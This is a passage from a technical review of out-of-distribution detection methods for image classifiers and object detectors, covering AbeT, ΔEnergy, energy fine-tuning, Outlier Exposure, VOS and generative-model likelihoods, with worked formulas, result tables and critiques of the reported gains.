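Generalized ODIN was better at detecting a change of style but worse at detecting a new class. Only new classes are OOD under the definition used here, so the row for new classes is the relevant one.

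### The two temperatures in AbeT

AbeT keeps the cosine similarities and the extra layer of Generalized ODIN, but calls the divisor a temperature, T(x), and scores inputs by energy. Putting T(x) into the energy formula in both places where T occurs gives

s(x) = T(x) log Σ_k exp(h_k(x)/T(x))

LeVine and colleagues delete the factor in front (the "ablation" in the name), which leaves

s(x) = log Σ_k exp(h_k(x)/T(x))

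The two uses of T(x) have opposite effects on the score. We can see this by changing only the temperature for an image with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 to three classes.

| T(x) | Score with the front factor | AbeT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 12.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

A higher temperature inside the exponentials shrinks the logits and lowers the score, but the front factor more than cancels this. If the similarities stay fixed, the derivative of the first formula with respect to T is the Shannon entropy of the class probabilities. This entropy is never negative, so a higher temperature never lowers that score. LeVine and colleagues expect the temperature to be high on unfamiliar inputs. If they are right, the front factor makes those inputs look more familiar.

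The network's logits are h_k(x)/T(x), so AbeT applies the ordinary energy score at T = 1, which has no learned parameters, to a network with a different last layer.

Removing the front factor lowered average FPR95 from 17.6% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10, from 76.1% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 57.8% to 43.4% on ImageNet-1k. The front factor plays no part in training, so these gains come from the change in formula alone, and they show that the temperature carries useful information. On CIFAR-10, correctly classified images had an average AbeT score of 33.3. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, an image with that score must have a temperature of about 0.03 or less. At such low temperatures, the version with the front factor nearly equals the largest cosine similarity, so it hardly uses the temperature.

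### Why the temperature might respond to unfamiliar inputs

The network never sees an OOD input in training, but LeVine and colleagues argue that it still learns to give such inputs a high T(x). When the network misclassifies a training image, a higher temperature reduces the loss by making the wrong prediction less confident. In their account, OOD images also get high temperatures because their features lie near those of misclassified images.

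They found some support for this on CIFAR-10. The average score was 20.9 for misclassified test images and 33.3 for correctly classified ones. They also took the ID test image closest in feature space to each Places365 image. The network classified 76.4% of these neighbours correctly, compared with 91.9% of all test images.

Hsu and colleagues expected the reverse for the same component. In their account, an image far from the bulk of the training data has low similarities to every class, and the network compensates by making the divisor small. LeVine and colleagues used Generalized ODIN as a baseline, with g as its score, and listed it among the scores that are higher for familiar inputs. Unless they reversed the sign, that contradicts their explanation of AbeT.

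The loss allows both effects. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss from 0.32 to 0.13 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 1.32 to 2.13 if the second class is correct. Hard images that the network classifies correctly therefore push the temperature down, and images that it misclassifies push it up. The balance should depend on how many training errors remain.

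An experiment with MNIST as ID data and Textures as OOD data fits this reading.

| Epoch | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy (%) | 48.6 | 88.3 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 98.2 |
| AbeT's AUROC (%) | 37.3 | 95.5 | 79.6 | 38.7 | 7.9 |

LeVine and colleagues present this as a limitation, saying that AbeT fails when few training images are misclassified. But an AUROC of 7.9% means that the ranking is almost completely reversed, as one would expect if the temperature had become lower for unfamiliar images than for digits. A user who trained until accuracy stopped improving would also end up with one of the worst detectors, and couldn't discover the problem from ID data alone.

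### Results on image classifiers

LeVine and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 for each CIFAR dataset and a ResNetv2-101 for ImageNet-1k, all from scratch. As OOD data, they used Textures, SVHN, cropped LSUN images and Places365 for CIFAR, and Textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places365 for ImageNet. The table also includes energy combined with ReAct.

| Average FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
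|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 39.7 / 92.6 | 70.6 / 78.0 | 71.0 / 82.7 |
| Energy with ReAct | 39.6 / 93.0 | 62.8 / 86.3 | 31.4 / 92.9 |
| Generalized ODIN | 26.9 / 94.3 | 47.1 / 90.7 | 52.8 / 84.0 |
| AbeT | 12.5 / 97.8 | 31.2 / 94.1 | 40.0 / 91.8 |

AbeT beats plain energy by a wide margin everywhere, but whether it beats energy with ReAct on ImageNet depends on which ReAct result one accepts. The table's 31.4% for energy with ReAct comes from the ReAct paper, which used a ResNet-50. LeVine and colleagues could not reproduce it with their ResNetv2-101 and measured 68.6% instead. With a DenseNet-121, they report 33.0% for AbeT, 51.3% for energy and 67.5% for ReAct. It is odd that ReAct did so much worse than plain energy, which it is meant to improve.

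The 43.43% reduction in FPR95 reported in AbeT's abstract is the average of three relative reductions, each for AbeT combined with another method. The largest is 77.8% on ImageNet, where FPR95 falls from 16.7% for energy combined with ASH to 3.7% for AbeT combined with ASH. AbeT alone has an FPR95 of 40.0%, far worse than energy combined with ASH. The combination of AbeT and ASH is impressive, but we can learn little from the average about the learned temperature by itself.

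### Segmentation and object detection

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and the detector looks for pixels that belong to unknown objects. LeVine and colleagues gave each pixel its own temperature and trained on street scenes from Mapillary and Cityscapes. On LostAndFound, which contains small obstacles on roads, AbeT had an FPR95 of 3.4%, compared with 15.6% for MaxLogit. RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images with obstacles such as cows and zebras, was much harder. AbeT's FPR95 there was 53.5%, only slightly better than the softmax score's 56.3%, although its AUROC was 81.6%, compared with 66.0% for softmax. PEBAL, a method that trains on outlier data, had a lower FPR95 on both datasets, at 0.8% and 44.6%. The competing scores used a public network, while AbeT used one that LeVine and colleagues trained themselves, whose segmentation accuracy was slightly lower.

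For object detection, AbeT added the learned temperature to a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, with COCO as OOD data. AUROC rose from 60.7% to 65.3%, but FPR95 was still 88.8%, so the detector accepted most of the OOD objects.

### How much of the gain comes from the temperature?

AbeT differs from plain energy in its learned temperature, its cosine similarities and its training run. On CIFAR-10, LeVine and colleagues kept the learned temperature but replaced the cosine similarities with the usual inner products. FPR95 then averaged 30.4% across the four results they report, compared with 12.5% for the full method and 39.7% for energy on an ordinary network. About 18 of the 27 points gained therefore depend on the cosine similarities. The other nine can't be confidently credited to the temperature, because LeVine and colleagues copied the energy figures from an earlier paper instead of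 training a matching network.

The missing experiment would test a network with cosine similarities and one well-chosen fixed temperature. Hsu and colleagues came close by setting g to 1, and found that the learned divisor did better on CIFAR-10. But this comparison handicaps the fixed version, because with g = 1 the cosine logits lie between −1 and 1, so a ten-class network can never give any class a probability above 45%.

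The cosine similarities may help even without a learned temperature, because they ignore the length of the feature vector. Wei and colleagues greatly improved even the plain softmax score by removing the size of the logits from the loss. *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and traces errors of the energy score to its mixing of length and direction, which lets long OOD vectors be mistaken for in-distribution ones. AbeT does not remove length entirely, since T(x) is computed from the full feature vector. On present evidence, the learned temperature clearly helps within a network built for it, but nobody has shown how much it adds beyond the new last layer.

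The learned temperature adds only 64 parameters to a ResNet-20 that has about 275,000, and only about 1% to the time of a forward pass. But someone must train or fine-tune the classifier with the score in mind, so AbeT can't be used on a downloaded network that must stay unchanged. Accuracy can also suffer. LeVine and colleagues report that it stayed within 1% of the baseline, but Hsu and colleagues saw it fall from 78.5% to 75.8% with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Heavy dropout reduced the fall to about one point. Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues (2024), in *ATS*, cite training time and possible loss of accuracy as reasons to adapt the temperature post-hoc instead.

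### ΔEnergy: a change in energy

*ΔEnergy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar name but uses a rather different idea. Its score is for vision-language models such as CLIP, and computing it involves no learning. The method takes the cosine similarities between an image and a short text for each class, divides them by a fixed temperature of 0.01 and computes the energy. It then sets the highest similarity to zero, computes the energy again, and uses the increase as the score. The increase is large when one class stands out. The recommended version does this separately for the two classes with the highest similarities and averages the increases.

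The version that resets only one class is almost the softmax score in another form. Resetting a similarity to zero leaves a term exp(0) = 1 in the sum, which is negligible, since at this temperature a class with a similarity of just 0.1 contributes about 22,000. If p_1 is the top class probability, the score is therefore very nearly −log(1 − p_1), which ranks inputs exactly as p_1 does. With two classes it becomes

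s(x) ≈ −½ [log(1 − p_1) + log(1 − p_2)]

An image whose probability is split evenly between two dog breeds then scores 0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 for its top two classes scores 0.65. Like energy and GEN, this version can rate an image as familiar even when the classifier gives two classes similar probabilities.

Zhu and colleagues support ΔEnergy with two theorems, both of which need strong assumptions. In one, they prove that an ID input scores higher than an OOD input if it has the higher top similarity and the remaining classes contribute about equally for both inputs. The softmax score, MaxLogit and energy would also order the two inputs correctly under those conditions. By the same theorem, ΔEnergy separates the inputs by a larger gap than the softmax score does, but AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order.

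The other theorem states that ΔEnergy has a false positive rate no higher than that of MCM, the softmax score applied to CLIP's similarities. It requires a top similarity of at most τ ln 2, where τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.01 that is 0.007, so even the best-matching text is nearly unrelated to the image. The proof also gives both scores the same threshold and shows that ΔEnergy is smaller, so fewer OOD inputs pass, but so do fewer ID inputs. Halving the softmax score would lower the false positive rate in the same way.

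The measured gains are more persuasive, though modest. With 40% of the ImageNet-1k classes as ID data and the rest as OOD data, FPR95 was 46.4% for ΔEnergy, 53.3% for MCM and 76.7% for energy. Resetting one class instead of two gave ΔEnergy an FPR95 of 49.6%. By the approximation above, the one-class version should match MCM at the same temperature, so part of the improvement probably comes from a difference in settings. Zhu and colleagues chose two classes after trying one to six on this test.

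The learned part is a separate training objective, "energy-based bound maximization" (called EBM here). Training freezes both CLIP encoders and uses 16 images per class to learn only a few vectors that replace the words around each class name. For each image, it keeps the feature elements that contribute most to the match with the best class and masks the others. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty that grows with the energy of the masked image minus that of the full image. A third theorem shows that ΔEnergy is at least the negative of this difference if resetting the top similarity changes the prediction enough. Reducing the difference therefore raises a lower bound on the scores of training images, but it doesn't limit the scores of OOD images, which could rise too.

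These experiments separate the effect of training from the effect of the score, unlike the AbeT experiments. The table gives average FPR95 on PACS and VLCS, two collections of known classes in varied styles, with textures, food and other objects as OOD data.

| Average FPR95 | MCM | ΔEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 27.2 | 25.5 |
| After EBM training | 22.2 | 21.0 |

Training lowered FPR95 by about five points with either score, and changing the score lowered it by one or two. The training took 18 minutes on one graphics card, the same as ordinary prompt tuning, because the large encoders never change.

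## Energy trained against outliers: energy fine-tuning and VOS

AbeT learns from ID data alone. Liu and colleagues' energy fine-tuning also uses outliers, training the classifier to give them high energy and ID images low energy. The score formula stays the same, but the weights that produce the logits are fitted for detection as well as classification. VOS, a later method, adds learned parameters to the formula and uses synthetic outliers.

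### Energy fine-tuning

Energy fine-tuning makes use of the freedom that ordinary training leaves in the overall level of the logits. It adds a penalty on the energy to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p(y | x_in) + λ [max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²]

Here x_in is an ID training image with label y, and x_out is an outlier, which needs no label. The loss penalizes an ID image if its energy is above the margin m_in and an outlier if its energy is below m_out. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

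For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. Suppose an ID image has an energy of −11.19 and an outlier −7.11, like the CIFAR-10 and SVHN images compared earlier. The ID image's energy is 11.81 too high, which adds 0.1 × 11.81² = 13.9 to the loss. The outlier's energy is 2.11 too low, which adds 0.1 × 2.11² = 0.4. Training therefore lowers the ID image's energy and raises the outlier's, pushing much harder on the ID image's, until they reach −23 and −5 and the penalties are zero.

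The paper's main text reverses the candidate margins, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. The appendix gives the best values in the order used here, and the loss makes sense only with this order. If m_in were −5 and m_out were −23, neither image in the example would incur a penalty, even if their energies were exchanged.

Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin for the gap between the two energies. The gap could stabilise while the energies themselves did not, and training was more stable with two margins. One NeurIPS reviewer still doubted that both margins were necessary, but accepted them if they helped preserve classification accuracy. Detection was not very sensitive to m_out, but a very low m_in made the loss hard to optimise and worsened detection.

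### Comparison with Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed in 2018, is an older way of training with outliers. It teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the K classes when it receives an outlier, by adding a multiple of this term to the loss:

−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x_out)

The detector then uses the ordinary softmax score. Outlier Exposure constrains only the gaps between an outlier's logits, so the logits (5, 5, 5) and (−5, −5, −5) satisfy it equally well. Energy fine-tuning instead constrains the logits' overall level, so an outlier can still have a top probability of 99% if all its logits are low enough.

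Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same WideResNet with each method for ten epochs. They took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, and removed the ones that also appear in CIFAR. Energy fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics card. The table gives averages over their six OOD datasets.

| | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | AUROC | Test error | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | AUROC | Test error |
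|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.01 | 91.88 | 5.16 | 73.60 | 79.56 | 24.04 |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.53 | 98.30 | 5.32 | 58.10 | 85.19 | 24.30 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.32 | 98.92 | 4.87 | 47.55 | 88.46 | 24.58 |

Both methods improve greatly on the fixed score for CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning leads Outlier Exposure by an average of 10.6 points, but much of this lead comes from SVHN, where it lowered FPR95 from 65.9% to 29.0%. On the other five datasets, the average lead was about 5 points. Training on outliers also helped little with some kinds of image. On the resized LSUN images, the energy fine-tuned network had an FPR95 of 64.8%, while the Mahalanobis score reached 21.2% without any fine-tuning of the network.

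The SVHN result is probably due in part to a weak baseline. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) tested the CIFAR-100 networks that each method's inventors had released. On SVHN, Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 34.4%, about half what Liu and colleagues got when they did the fine-tuning themselves. Energy fine-tuning had 20.6%. Over six test sets, including two kinds of noise, Outlier Exposure averaged 34.9% and energy fine-tuning averaged 33.0%. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure was slightly better, at 8.3% against 9.0%.

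Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained networks with a different outlier collection, OpenImages. Outlier Exposure was again slightly ahead, but it trained with outliers for 100 epochs and energy fine-tuning for only ten. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy more than in the original experiments, from 77.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100. There is therefore good evidence that energy fine-tuning is much better than a fixed score, but not that it is better than Outlier Exposure.

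### VOS: synthetic outliers in feature space

Real outliers can be hard to obtain because someone must collect a varied set of images and remove any that show an ID class. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it, after other researchers found offensive pictures in it. *VOS*, or virtual outlier synthesis (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), avoids real outliers by generating artificial feature vectors during training. Yixuan Li is again a co-author.

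The main application of VOS is object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a picture and classifies it. The detector scores each box separately because the same street scene can contain both familiar cars and an unfamiliar moose.

VOS first fits the same class Gaussians as the Mahalanobis score, with means μ_k and a shared covariance Σ. It keeps updating these estimates from a stored queue of up to 1,000 objects per class. It then looks for points v where the density of the class is below a small threshold ε:

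N(v; μ_k, Σ) < ε

Du and colleagues draw 10,000 random vectors from each Gaussian and keep only the one with the lowest density. This virtual outlier has no corresponding picture, but the network's last layer turns it into logits just as it does with the features of a real object.

With 1,024 features, a virtual outlier chosen as the least likely of 10,000 draws from a class's Gaussian is only about 8% farther from the class mean than an ordinary draw. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the largest of 10,000 is around 1,200, which gives a distance ratio of √(1200/1024), or about 1.08. Du and colleagues want outliers this close so that the network learns a tight boundary around each class. *ARES* (2025) argues that imitating outliers from ID data limits their quality, and generates them farther from the ID region. *Non-parametric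 Outlier Synthesis* instead drops the Gaussian assumption.

### The weighted energy and the learned boundary

VOS changes the energy formula by giving each class a learned weight w_k:

E(x) = −log Σ_k w_k exp(f_k(x))

Because w_k exp(f_k) equals exp(f_k + log w_k), weighting a class by w_k has the same effect as adding log w_k to its logit. The weights affect only the detection score, and the classifier still uses the original logits. In a two-class network with weights of 3 and 0.5, an object with logits (6, 2) has a weighted energy score of 7.10 and one with logits (2, 6) has a score of 5.41, whereas the ordinary energy score is 6.02 for both.

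The weights must not be negative, because the logarithm would then be undefined for some inputs. PyTorch-OOD, a software library for OOD detection, replaces negative weights with zero in its version of VOS (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*).

A small network φ then takes the energy as its only input, and a logistic function converts its output into a probability that the object is in-distribution:

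p(ID | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E(x))))

This probability is the detection score. The loss for one real object x and one virtual outlier v is

L_uncertainty = −log p(ID | x) − log(1 − p(ID | v))

For example, let φ(E) = E + 7. A real object with an energy of −10 has φ = −3, so the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. A virtual outlier with an energy of −4 has φ = 3, so its probability of being in-distribution is 5% and its loss is also 0.05. The boundary lies at an energy of −7, but training can move it by changing φ. Du and colleagues add 0.1 times this loss to the usual object-detection loss for the last third of training. (They introduce it with a simpler loss that counts errors, but the printed formula has its conditions reversed and would reward negative energies for outliers.)

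The VOS paper gives two reasons for preferring this loss to fixed margins. First, the squared hinge penalty in energy fine-tuning requires tuning m_in and m_out, whereas φ learns where the boundary should lie. Second, the output is a probability, unlike the energy. The paper justifies the class weights by noting that some classes in object-detection datasets have far more examples than others.

If φ always rises with energy, it cannot change the ranking of inputs, so AUROC and FPR95 are the same as for the weighted energy alone, and φ helps only during training. The first version of VOS used logistic regression, where φ is a straight line. A nonlinear network replaced it in May 2022 and was "slightly better", according to the project's repository at deeplearning-wisc.

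The learned weights rose with the number of training objects in each class, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that learning them is worthwhile. The weights probably rose because VOS generates the same number of outliers for every class, while most real objects come from the common classes, so an object that resembles a common class is more likely to be real. But the logits of a classifier trained with cross-entropy already reflect class frequency, so the trend alone does not show that the weights are needed.

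### Results and ablations

Du and colleagues trained object detectors on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, and on BDD-100k, a set of driving scenes. The OOD images came from COCO and OpenImages and were checked by hand to confirm that they contained no ID classes. The table gives FPR95 with a ResNet-50 backbone. The CSI method trains the network to recognise rotated images.

| FPR95 | VOC: COCO | VOC: OpenImages | BDD: COCO | BDD: OpenImages |
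|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 70.99 | 73.13 | 80.94 | 79.04 |
| Energy score | 56.89 | 58.69 | 60.06 | 54.97 |
| Generalized ODIN | 59.57 | 70.28 | 57.27 | 50.17 |
| CSI | 59.91 | 57.41 | 47.10 | 37.06 |
| VOS | 47.53 | 51.33 | 44.27 | 35.54 |

VOS has the lowest FPR95 in every column, and the object detector's accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. VOS improves on the plain energy score by 7 to 20 points. But on BDD-100k, its lead over CSI is only 1.5 to 3 points, and the standard deviation across three VOS runs was about 2 points.

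In the ablation study, they changed one component of VOS at a time, with COCO as OOD data.

| | VOC: FPR95 | VOC: AUROC | BDD: FPR95 | BDD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 56.89 | 83.69 | 60.06 | 77.48 |
| VOS with all weights equal to 1 | 51.59 | 88.64 | 49.25 | 85.35 |
| VOS with the squared hinge loss | 49.75 | 87.90 | 54.29 | 83.47 |
| VOS with outliers as an extra class | 65.25 | 85.26 | 52.98 | 85.91 |
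| Full VOS | 47.53 | 88.70 | 44.27 | 86.87 |

Learning the weights lowered FPR95 by 4 to 5 points. It had no real effect on AUROC for PASCAL VOC but raised AUROC by 1.5 points for BDD-100k. More than half of VOS's improvement over the plain energy score remains when every weight is 1, so most of the improvement comes from training against outliers.

The logistic loss beat the squared hinge loss by 10 points of FPR95 on BDD-100k but by only 2 on PASCAL VOC, where the standard deviation for full VOS was 2.9. The size of the advantage also depends on how well Du and colleagues tuned the two margins. But the hinge loss reduced the object detector's accuracy by about two points on both datasets.

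The VOS paper describes its loss as "completely hyperparameter-free", which is true of the formula but not of the method, because someone still has to choose the loss weight, how extreme the outliers should be, how many objects to store and when to start applying the loss. In a test with noisy PASCAL VOC images as OOD data, FPR95 rose from 54.7% to 76.3% when the ten lowest-density draws per class were kept instead of only the lowest. Raising the loss weight from 0.1 to 0.5 severely worsened both detection and accuracy. Some of the smaller differences look like noise, since FPR95 rose and fell irregularly as the number of outliers grew.

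The source of the outliers mattered more than the weights or the loss. The next table compares ways of making outliers, with PASCAL VOC as the in-distribution data and COCO as the OOD data.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.69 |
| Images from a generative network | 83.67 |
| Blends of two ID objects | 61.23 to 63.99 |
| ID features with added noise | 66.67 to 68.02 |
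| Boxes the network had rejected as background | 63.45 to 77.26 |
| Pure Gaussian noise in feature space | 85.98 |
| VOS | 88.70 |

Most of the alternatives performed worse than training with no outliers. Blends and slightly noisy features are probably too similar to real objects, so the network learns to give high energy to familiar ones. Pure noise, which requires no model of the classes, came within three points of VOS.

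Real outliers still have an advantage over synthetic ones, though its size varies. With real OpenImages outliers, Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 90.2% on the same test, only slightly above VOS. The difference is much larger on CIFAR-10, where VOS reduced the average FPR95 of a WideResNet from 33.0% to 24.9%, whereas Liu and colleagues reached 3.3% by fine-tuning on 80 Million Tiny Images.

### What the training estimates

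Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a detector trained with outliers would learn if it had unlimited data and flexibility. For the logistic loss, suppose training draws an ID input with probability π and an outlier with probability 1 − π. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the two groups, and let q be the probability of being in-distribution that the detector gives to x. The input x then contributes

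−π p_in(x) log q − (1 − π) p_out(x) log(1 − q)

to the expected loss. An ideal detector can choose q separately for every x. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

π p_in(x) / q = (1 − π) p_out(x) / (1 − q)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p_in(x) / p_out(x)) + log(π / (1 − π))

The last term is the same for every input, so the detector ranks inputs by the ratio of ID density to outlier density. In VOS, the left-hand side is −φ(E(x)) and the densities are over feature vectors.

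The squared hinge loss leads to the same ranking. Let r be the probability that x is in-distribution, given the mixture of ID inputs and outliers used in training. For energies between the two margins, the expected penalty is proportional to

r (E − m_in)² + (1 − r)(m_out − E)²

which is smallest at E = r m_in + (1 − r) m_out. With margins of −23 and −5, an input that is equally likely to come from either group gets an energy of −14, and one with r = 0.9 gets −21.2. The ideal energy therefore falls steadily as r rises, and r rises with the density ratio. Cross-entropy does not interfere, because the network can reach any energy by shifting all its logits together.

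The ideal energy after fine-tuning follows the ratio of the in-distribution density to the outlier density, and it follows the in-distribution density alone only when the outliers are uniform over the input space. Liu and colleagues' claim that energy is aligned with the density of inputs is therefore not true in general of their own fine-tuned networks. For an ideal network, neither the choice between a hinge and a logistic loss nor the use of learned class weights changes how inputs are ranked, so any benefit from these choices must come from making a real network easier to train with limited data.

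The outliers supply the denominator, so they determine which inputs count as unfamiliar. The table shows the logarithm of the ratio for two choices of outliers, with ID data drawn as in the earlier example from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

| x | Outliers centred on 2, variance 1 | Outliers centred on 0, variance 9 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10.0 | −6.0 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.7 |

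The point −4 is extremely rare in the ID data, but it gets the highest score in the first column because it is even rarer among the outliers. It gets the lowest score in the second column.

Suppose VOS is trained on a single class whose features are exactly Gaussian. Beyond the threshold ε, the virtual outliers follow the same Gaussian as the real features, so the ratio is constant there. An ideal detector would therefore give every point outside the boundary the same score, however far away it was. Du and colleagues describe their aim as finding a boundary, which they consider simpler than estimating a density. But the loss does not determine how VOS ranks unfamiliar objects beyond that boundary. Their ranking depends on how the network extends the score.

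Outlier Exposure has a different ideal. With s(x) as its softmax score and r as before, Bitterwolf and colleagues show that

s(x) = r [max_k p(k | x, ID) − 1/K] + 1/K

The score combines the density ratio with the classifier's certainty about the label, and this has a drawback. One-euro coins, for example, have a national design on one side and a common design on the other. The common side doesn't show the country, so a network that classifies coins by country gives every country the same probability for that side. If the outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure trains the network to give every country the same probability for the chips too, so the score cannot separate the chips from the common sides. A detector based on the ratio alone could separate them easily.

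Including the classifier's confidence can still help when the test inputs differ from the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying the ratio r by the largest class probability as the safest choice when the situation is unknown, because an input then needs high values of both to score well.

### How the choice of outliers shows up in practice

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the uniform case, where the ratio reduces to the ID density, by training a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. The network separated the two perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other test sets was 45.9%, slightly worse than chance. Almost no random noise resembles a photograph, so the training gave the network no information about which photographs are unfamiliar.

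Natural images work much better as outliers, but the choice of images still matters. When CIFAR-100 was the OOD data for a CIFAR-10 network, energy fine-tuning had an FPR95 of 30.0% with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers and 65.6% with OpenImages, compared with about 60% for the softmax score of an ordinary network. One reason may be that both CIFAR datasets were drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, so its images closely match CIFAR-100 in style.

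The ratio also reflects differences unrelated to image content. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that if the ID images and outliers had been shrunk by different resizing methods, networks learned to recognise the resizing. These networks separated the two training sets perfectly but failed on other OOD datasets.

### A test on plant diseases

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR and a few standard collections. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared several methods on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves that were either healthy or had one of four diseases. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained first on ImageNet and then on the leaves. The outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, and the OOD test sets were cars, textures and flowers. Shah set m_in to the median energy of the leaves and m_out to that of the outliers, both computed with the classifier before energy fine-tuning, instead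 of reusing the CIFAR margins.

| AUROC / FPR95 (%) | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 48.2 / 100.0 | 77.5 / 94.2 | 41.5 / 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 51.6 / 99.5 | 77.7 / 95.6 | 40.4 / 99.6 | 93.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3 / 55.1 | 93.3 / 27.6 | 82.6 / 84.7 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8 / 30.6 | 94.2 / 23.1 | 95.2 / 21.2 | 92.3 |
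| Extra class for outliers | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.1 | 94.4 |

The results do not support Shah's description of the plain energy score as a "meaningful improvement" over the softmax score. AUROC rose by 3.4 points on cars, barely changed on textures and fell by about a point on flowers. At the usual threshold, both scores classed nearly all the OOD images as in-distribution. Energy fine-tuning greatly improved detection on all three test sets and clearly beat Outlier Exposure on cars and flowers, though it lowered accuracy by about one point.

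The softmax AUROC for flowers is 41.5% in the table but 58% in the text. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 41.5% into 58.5%, so Shah may have done this in one of the two calculations. The softmax score is close to chance either way.

Shah also computed the average distance from each test image to its five nearest training images in feature space. In the original classifier, this distance separated leaves from flowers with an AUROC of 81%, so the features already contained much of the information needed to tell them apart, but the logits did not reflect it. After energy fine-tuning, the distance reached an AUROC of 98%, compared with 95% for the energy score. Fine-tuning therefore changed the features themselves, which helps explain the gains.

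The extra class did best, with almost perfect detection and the highest accuracy. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it relies on labelled outliers from the start, but energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis also implies that the two methods should rank inputs the same way under ideal conditions. The difference may come from training, since Shah trained the extra-class network from ImageNet weights but started energy fine-tuning from the finished leaf classifier. In the VOS ablation, an extra class did worse than the energy loss, so neither approach is consistently better.

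The learning rate affected stability more than any other setting. When it was too high, the energies violated both margins at once and no gap formed between leaves and outliers. Shah ran only small searches for good settings, on a single Apple M2 processor, so some of the differences between methods may reflect tuning.

The three test sets should also be relatively easy to tell from leaves, and none contains an apple disease missing from the training data, the case that would matter more to a grower. With the ImageNet-O outliers, the network learns how leaves differ from other objects, which may not help it recognise a leaf with an unfamiliar disease.

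## HEAT: a neural network that corrects a simpler density

A detector trained on outliers learns how ID data differs from those outliers, so it depends on which outliers are used. A neural network could avoid this dependence by learning the density of the ID data alone, without assuming that the features are Gaussian. HEAT, short for hybrid energy-based model in the feature space, starts from a simple density and trains a network only to correct it, because densities that neural networks learned from scratch had failed badly at OOD detection.

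### High likelihood for the wrong images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow and compared the densities it gave to test images from its training dataset and to images from other datasets. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density per dimension.

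| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

In both cases, the model gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore had a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

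A model of celebrity faces also gave SVHN images higher likelihoods, and a model of ImageNet did the same for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also gave out-of-distribution images higher likelihoods. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. The failure is not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

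Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the spread of the pixel values. The two datasets have similar averages, but SVHN's values vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For example, suppose the model is a standard normal distribution in each of 3,072 dimensions. Apart from a constant, its own samples have an average log density of −3,072/2 = −1,536. Points with the same mean but half the standard deviation have a higher average, −384, even though the model would practically never generate one. Moving the pixels of real images towards mid-grey raised their likelihood, as this account predicts. The full calculation covers only a restricted version of Glow, so it doesn't prove that variance causes every such failure.

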